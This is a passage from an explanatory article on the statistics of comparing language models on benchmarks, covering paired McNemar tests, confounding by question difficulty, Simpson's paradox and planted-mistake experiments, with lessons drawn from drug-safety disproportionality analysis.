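The calculations so far treat the two models' results as separate samples. When both models answer the same questions, a *paired comparison* is usually more precise. Wang gives the example of two students who score 50% and 60% on exams in different years. The second student may just have had an easier exam. If both had taken the same exam, the gap would be stronger evidence that the second student is better. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, but by only 8 in a paired one.

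Le and colleagues found that, with the whole file in the prompt, 21.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's unit tests for Rust passed (interval 18.6% to 23.8%), compared with 17.9% of GPT-5.2's (15.5% to 20.4%). The intervals overlap, and a test that treated the models as having worked on different functions would give a p-value of about 0.08. Because both models worked on the same functions, the researchers could use a paired test, which gave a p-value of 0.0013.

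They used *McNemar's test*, which counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, questions on which the models agree carry no information about a difference between them. If *b* is the number that only the first model got right and *c* the number that only the second got right, the test statistic is

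(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When the counts are small, an exact version of the test is better. If the models are equally good, each question they disagree on is like a coin toss, so the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares models on Yiddish, uses this version, and the *evalci* software switches to it for fewer than 25 disagreements.

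For the two invented models, suppose the question-by-question results are:

| Invented example | Both failed | Only older failed | Only newer failed | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 8 | 7 | 2 | 23 |
| Other subjects | 10 | 35 | 4 | 111 |

In geometry, the models disagree on nine questions, and the newer model is right on seven of them. The exact p-value is 0.18, so the improvement in geometry could be luck. In the other subjects, the newer model is right on 35 of the 39 questions on which the models disagree, and the p-value is below one in a million.

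The two p-values don't show that the newer model improved only in the other subjects, or that geometry lagged behind. Greenland and colleagues illustrate this kind of mistake with two medical trials that find the same effect. The trials look contradictory because one is less precise, so its p-value is 0.13 while the other's is 0.003.

To find out whether geometry lagged behind, the analyst has to compare the two improvements directly. Geometry's risk ratio is 1.33 for the older model and 2.86 for the newer one, or 2.14 times as high. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for that 2.14 would be 0.9 to 5.1, which includes no change. Pairing narrows it. Within each category, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' error rates is approximately

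questions only one model failed / (older model's failures × newer model's failures)

The variance is 9 / (15 × 10) = 0.060 for geometry and 39 / (45 × 14) = 0.062 for the other subjects. The square root of their sum is the standard error, 0.35, which gives an interval of 1.1 to 4.2. The evidence therefore weakly favours slower improvement in geometry.

Pairing doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models with similar scores on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly whether or not the test was paired, but only three did after a Bonferroni correction. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if they do.

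Analysts can also pair failure modes by task. For each task, they record whether each model failed because of a reasoning error, counting a success as "no". They then apply McNemar's test to the tasks where the models differ. This compares how often the models make reasoning errors, so a model can't look worse just because it makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. The test requires labels for both models on the same tasks. Separate samples of each model's failures, like those in *APEX-Accounting*, may cover different tasks, so a difference in failure modes could come from the tasks instead of the models.

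## When does a high factor say something about the cause?

A high factor is good evidence about a cause only after someone has ruled out the other likely explanations or, better, changed the suspected cause and seen the failures change. Calling a model weak at geometry can mean that it fails geometry questions more often, that something about geometry makes it fail them, or that fixing that problem would raise its score. The invented model's factor of 2.08 supports only the first claim.

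That is enough for some decisions. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with geometry can use its 25% error rate whatever the reason for it, as long as their questions resemble those on the test. A developer who wants to buy geometry problems for training also needs to know the cause of the excess, which could be faulty questions or hard ones.

### Confounding by difficulty

Suppose the writer of the invented test took most of the geometry questions from competitions, and that teachers rated all 200 questions as hard or easy before any model saw them. The 24 failures then divide like this:

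| Invented example | Hard questions failed | Easy questions failed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 10 of 32 (31%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| Other subjects | 10 of 32 (31%) | 4 of 128 (3%) |
| Whole test | 20 of 64 (31%) | 4 of 136 (3%) |

The model fails hard questions equally often in geometry and elsewhere. Geometry has a higher overall error rate because 80% of its questions are hard, compared with 20% of other questions. This is *confounding*, where a third factor, here difficulty, is related to both the category and failure and so creates an association between them.

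*Standardisation* corrects for this by changing geometry's expected count, which was originally 4.8. Instead of the overall error rate, it applies the hard questions' error rate to the hard ones and the easy questions' error rate to the easy ones:

32 × (20 / 64) + 8 × (4 / 136) = 10 + 0.24 = 10.2

Geometry has 10 failures, so its factor falls from 2.08 to 10 / 10.2, or 0.98.

The rate difference has a similar correction, the *Mantel–Haenszel* method. It finds the gap between geometry and the other subjects at each level of difficulty (0 points for hard questions, −3.1 for easy ones) and averages the gaps. Each gap has a weight of

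n₁ × n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of geometry and other questions at that level. The weights are 16 and 7.5, and the average gap is −1 point. Before the correction it was 16 points.

The adjusted factor is no more certain than the original one. Nearly all the information comes from the hard questions, where the risk ratio is 1.0 with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.1. Difficulty is enough to explain the excess, but the model could still be twice as likely to fail a hard geometry question as any other hard question.

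The result also depends on how the analyst measures difficulty. If "hard" means the model failed the question, the adjusted factor is exactly 1 for any category on any test. All ten geometry failures would count as hard, with an error rate of 100%, and the other 30 questions as easy, with an error rate of 0%, so the expected count would equal the actual count of 10.

Using other models' failures to define difficulty is a milder form of the same mistake. If every current model is weak at geometry, geometry questions will count as hard, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the shared weakness. It's safer to use a measure that doesn't depend on models, such as ratings made in advance, the time people need, or the number of steps in the reference solution. Even then, two difficulty levels may be too coarse, because the hard geometry questions could be harder than the other hard ones.

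Dividing difficulty into finer levels takes more data than a small breakdown has. We would expect only 0.24 failures from geometry's eight easy questions, so observing zero is almost no evidence. Ten subjects and five levels of difficulty would make 50 groups, averaging four questions and half a failure each. If a level had only geometry questions, or no geometry questions, an analyst couldn't compare geometry with other subjects at that level. With 24 failures, an analyst can adjust for little more than one factor with two or three levels.

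### When the adjustment is wrong

Suppose instead that the geometry questions are hard because of what geometry involves, not because the writer chose especially hard ones. Solving them requires keeping track of a figure over many steps, which the model fails to do. Geometry then causes failures by making the questions harder, so adjusting for difficulty removes the effect the developer wants to measure. It would be like studying whether smoking is harmful by comparing only smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs.

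The table of failures would be identical in both cases, so the analyst can't calculate from it which factor to believe and has to find out how the writer chose the questions. The 0.98 factor is the better guide to the model's ability in geometry if the competition questions are there because the writer happened to have a book of them, and 2.08 is better if any fair set of geometry questions would be this hard. Both explanations may be partly true, in which case it makes sense to report both factors.

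Adjusting for something that happens during the attempt, such as answer length, is even riskier. A long answer may be a sign that the attempt is already failing, so comparing only answers of the same length can hide a real weakness or create a false one.

### A 37-point gap that mostly goes away

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the results of a real benchmark in several ways. In each of the benchmark's 1,632 tasks, a language model stands in for a piece of software, such as a database or a game. The model reads a history of actions and predicts what the software will return after the next one.

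In 155 of the tasks, the correct prediction is an error message or a refusal. Twenty models got 53.2% of these right, compared with 16.2% of the other tasks. These tasks were 9.5% of the benchmark but only 5.5% of the failures, a factor of 0.58. Models seem especially good at predicting when an action can't work.

But 153 of the 155 tasks are of the simplest kind, in which the action changes nothing in the software. Many also came from the same few templates. Comparing like with like shrinks the gap:

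| Tasks compared | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 37.0 points |
| Only tasks in which the action changes nothing | 13.4 points |
| Only tasks from the same template (Mantel–Haenszel) | 4.6 points |
| All tasks, in a regression that also allows for the model, the template and other task features | 7.4 points (interval −2.4 to 17.3) |

The last interval includes zero, so there may be no effect specific to errors. The comparison within templates uses the 11 templates that produce both kinds of task.

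Adjustment also reordered the benchmark's subject areas. Models did worst in mathematics and science, where 87% of the tasks involve an action that changes things it doesn't name, such as a deletion that also affects dependent records. Models rarely get these tasks right in any area. In games, where they did best, the proportion is 44%. Saban and colleagues used a regression to estimate what the models would score in each area if all the areas had the same mix of tasks:

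| Area | Success rate | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 27.8% | 23.2% |
| Business software | 25.5% | 16.0% |
| Code | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| Dialogue | 11.8% | 21.4% |
| Mathematics and science | 11.7% | 23.2% |

After the adjustment, mathematics and science rise from last place to level with games, and business software drops from second place to last. The adjustment is reasonable because the task mix largely reflects how the researchers built the benchmark. They generated most of the far-reaching tasks themselves, and the number of tasks in each area depended on which software they had available.

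Whether a factor looks like a cause can depend on what you adjust for. Models scored 30.8 points lower when the prediction depended on an event more than 40 steps back in the history, which on its own would suggest that they forget. The gap was still 25.1 points when comparing only tasks that test the same skill, but it disappeared when comparing only tasks from the same template (+1.8 points, interval −1.6 to 5.2).

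That still doesn't prove that distance is harmless. Only 21 of the 62 templates have tasks on both sides of the 40-step line, and the templates with the longest histories, 720 steps or more, have no short versions to compare with. Nobody can separate the effect of distance from the effect of the template for these long templates. Saban and colleagues therefore report which groups of tasks are hard, but don't claim that distance causes the errors.

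### Simpson's paradox

Sometimes a pattern in the whole data reverses inside every group, or nearly every group. This is called *Simpson's paradox*, and it happened in the same benchmark. Five templates produce both far-reaching tasks and tasks that change nothing. With the templates pooled, models succeeded on 51.9% of the far-reaching tasks and 67.2% of the others. Yet within each template they did at least as well on the far-reaching tasks, and on average 12 points better. The pooled figures showed the opposite because more of the far-reaching tasks came from the harder templates.

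Benchek and colleagues found another instance in their accounting benchmark. They ran five models on every task with budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50, and larger budgets raised the scores. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the marking criteria with $1 per task and 55.2% with $50. But within any one budget, every statistically significant correlation between spending and score across tasks was negative, because hard tasks use more tokens and still get lower scores.

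A developer who had only the results from the $50 budget might conclude that long deliberation harms the model and tell it to stop sooner. Benchek and colleagues could avoid this mistake because they set the budgets themselves and ran every task at all four. They compared each task with itself at different budgets, which kept difficulty constant.

### Inserting the errors on purpose

The same idea works for failure modes. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) counted the mistakes a model makes in logic puzzles, then planted some of them in the model's work to see how much damage they did.

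The benchmark has 900 grid puzzles in six families at three levels of difficulty. The researchers set the difficulty in advance, mostly by board size and the depth of deduction a solution requires, so it doesn't depend on which puzzles a model fails. For the diagnosis they used DeepSeek V3.2, an older model that shows its full working. GPT-5-mini read 750 of DeepSeek's attempts, drawn from five of the families, and gave each up to three labels. DeepSeek had failed 455 of the 750.

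Giving up was the most common label among the failures, at 76%, but it looks like a result of failing rather than a cause. Every attempt with this label was at least 22,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a model produces), so the model gave up only after long work that had probably already gone wrong. A developer who started with the most common label and trained the model to persist might not fix what caused the failures.

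The researchers chose four other modes that could plausibly be causes and tested them on two puzzle families. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands so that each has the stated number of bridges. In Undead, the player places monsters in a grid of mirrors so that the number visible from each edge matches a clue. The researchers gave DeepSeek roughly the first 15% of a correct solution and asked it to continue. It solved 66.2% of the Bridges puzzles and 44.7% of the Undead puzzles. They then repeated the test with one kind of mistake planted in the opening, using 300 puzzles from each family per condition.

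| Planted mistake | Share of the 455 failures | Change on Bridges | Change on Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment: persisting with a wrong start | 32% | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |
| Constraint forgetting: making a move that breaks the rules | 4% | −10.6 points | −11.3 points |
| State-tracking failure: losing track of the board | 18% | −7.8 points (not significant) | −11.7 points |
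| Repeated reasoning: going over the same moves again | 33% | −4.0 points (not significant) | −5.7 points (not significant) |

Constraint forgetting was the rarest of the four and cut accuracy by about 11 points, while repeated reasoning was the most common and had no measurable effect. Difficulty is probably a confounder again: a hard puzzle makes the model search for longer and repeat itself more, and also makes it more likely to fail.

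Base rates wouldn't have corrected the ranking. Maniparambil and colleagues also labelled the successful attempts, and constraint forgetting was about as common in those as in the failures, an overrepresentation factor of about 1. Repeated reasoning was clearly more common in the failures, so a careful analyst with a complete table would still have wrongly picked it as the cause.

They suggest that a broken rule does so much damage because the board and the list of moves still agree after an illegal move, so nothing looks wrong unless the model checks the rules. When they corrupted only the board, the list of moves was still correct, and the model could sometimes use it to recover.

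*TopoBench* reports in its introduction that premature commitment lowered accuracy by about 11 points on both puzzles, but this is right only for Undead. On Bridges, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 45.4%, the 20.8-point drop given in the results. The Bridges percentages are also consistent with each other only if 18 to 28 easy puzzles are missing from each condition. That matters little here, since weighting the three difficulty levels equally changes the drop from 20.8 to 20.3 points.

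### How far the experiment goes

Repeated reasoning had no measurable effect, but it may still have a real one. Combining the published intervals gives a change of between −12 and +4 points on Bridges, and between −13 and +2 on Undead. A drop as large as the one from constraint forgetting would be consistent with both ranges. In a check of whether extra text alone does harm, repeating correct moves didn't change accuracy, but a random control of the same length lowered it by a significant 9 points on Undead.

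The sizes of the four effects aren't strictly comparable either. For premature commitment, the researchers replaced the whole opening with a wrong path, while for constraint forgetting they changed only the last step. A planted mistake may also affect a model differently from one it makes itself. The model solved only 9% of hard Undead puzzles without a planted mistake, so its score had little room to drop. The experiment covers one model and two kinds of puzzle. The labels come from the model's written reasoning, which may not match how it reached its answers.

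The rarity of constraint forgetting still matters for deciding what to fix. It appeared in 4% of 455 failures, or about 18 attempts. If preventing it had turned every one of those into a success, DeepSeek's accuracy on the 750 attempts would have risen from 39.3% to 41.7%. The benefit of a fix depends on how often a mistake happens as well as how much harm it does each time. By that measure, premature commitment is a much better target, because it is both common and harmful. (The 4% may be too low, since a judge limited to three labels could easily leave out a subtle illegal move.)

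Knowing the cause of a failure may not be enough to fix it, though. Maniparambil and colleagues tried nine changes to the prompt to prevent premature commitment or help the model recover from it, including worked examples and advice to backtrack. On 100 medium and hard Bridges puzzles, the model solved 61% with the best of these prompts and 60% with the original. Telling the model to check its answer and correct any mistakes lowered the solve rate to 51%.

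Without tools, DeepSeek solved 20 of 50 hard Bridges puzzles, and 25 of its 30 failures (83%) were invalid boards. With the full set of tools, which rejected illegal moves and reported how many bridges each island still needed, it produced no invalid boards but still failed 25 puzzles. Most of the failures had only changed category, and an improvement of five puzzles could easily be luck. With a smaller set of tools, which accepted legal moves and displayed the board, 96% of the boards were valid, but the model solved only 13 puzzles.

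### Causal claims in drug safety

Drug-safety researchers have calculated ratios like the overrepresentation factor for more than two decades, so there is a record of how people interpret them. Confounding is a constant problem in their data. For example, reports about a drug for a serious illness will include complications of the illness itself.

Many published papers ignore this. *High prevalence of spin was found in pharmacovigilance studies using disproportionality analyses* (2021) reviewed 100 randomly chosen studies based on such ratios. Of these, 40 used causal language in the abstract or conclusion. In 63, the abstract was misleading in some way, either through causal language or through another problem, mostly a failure to mention the method's limitations.

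The claims can become stronger when other researchers repeat them. In *Are Causal Statements Reported in Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses*, Bernardeau, Revol and colleagues (2025) read 622 papers that cited the results of 30 such studies. Of the citing papers, 285 (45.8%) used unconditionally causal wording, such as that a drug increases the risk of an event. Only about a quarter described the result appropriately, for instance as a signal.

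Even when the original study's abstract had interpreted the result properly, 30% of the citing papers made an unconditional causal claim, compared with 56% when the abstract had made such a claim itself. This comparison is observational too, so it can't prove that better abstracts would lead to better citations.

The 30 studies aren't typical, because Bernardeau and colleagues chose the ones that got the most attention online. Judging the wording is also partly subjective. Two readers working independently agreed on 69% of the citing papers before discussing the rest. They counted "the drug is associated with" an event as ambiguous, because the ratio shows an association only between *reports* of the drug and *reports* of the event.

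One case concerns a group of diabetes drugs and pancreatitis. A journal first published the analysis online with "increased incidence" in the title, although the reports it analyzed can't measure incidence. After a drug company objected, the journal withdrew that version and printed the analysis under a different title.

*The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) presents READUS-PV, a reporting guideline from a group of 34 experts, with 32 recommendations for a paper's main text and 12 for its abstract. Under the guideline, authors should state whether they had a hypothesis in advance, give confidence intervals, and describe any steps they took to control confounding. They should also make clear that the analysis alone can't prove causation, and acknowledge in the abstract that it only generates or refines hypotheses.

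Nearly all of this would suit a failure breakdown. However, Fusaroli and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with similar guidelines is patchy, even in journals that endorse them. READUS-PV also covers only how to report an analysis, so a study could follow every item and still have a confounded result.

### Why calculate the factor at all?

Drug-safety researchers keep using these ratios because they need few resources and can find things that other methods miss. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* points out that reports are sometimes the main or only source of information on rare reactions that didn't show up in clinical trials. Experts use the ratio to pick out a few combinations from a great many, then read the individual cases and look for other evidence. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from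 spontaneous reporting systems*, regulators rarely base a decision on the ratio alone.

A failure breakdown can also help to choose which causes to test. Maniparambil and colleagues could plant only a handful of mistakes, and they identified candidates by first labelling hundreds of attempts. Premature commitment stood out in the labels and proved harmful in the experiment. Constraint forgetting was also harmful but hadn't stood out, so it makes sense to test a few rare but plausible causes as well.

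Experiments are also much easier with a benchmark than in drug safety, because a developer can change a question and ask it again. For the invented model, the developer could rewrite all 40 geometry questions as algebra, replacing each figure with coordinates and equations, and run the model on both versions. If the geometric wording causes the failures, the model should do better on the algebra.

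Suppose eight questions fail only in the original wording and one fails only as algebra. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.04, which is reasonable evidence that the wording matters. Both versions of all 40 questions need a fresh run, because some of the ten original failures would pass a second time by luck. The developer should also rewrite some questions from other subjects, in case rewriting makes questions easier whatever the subject.
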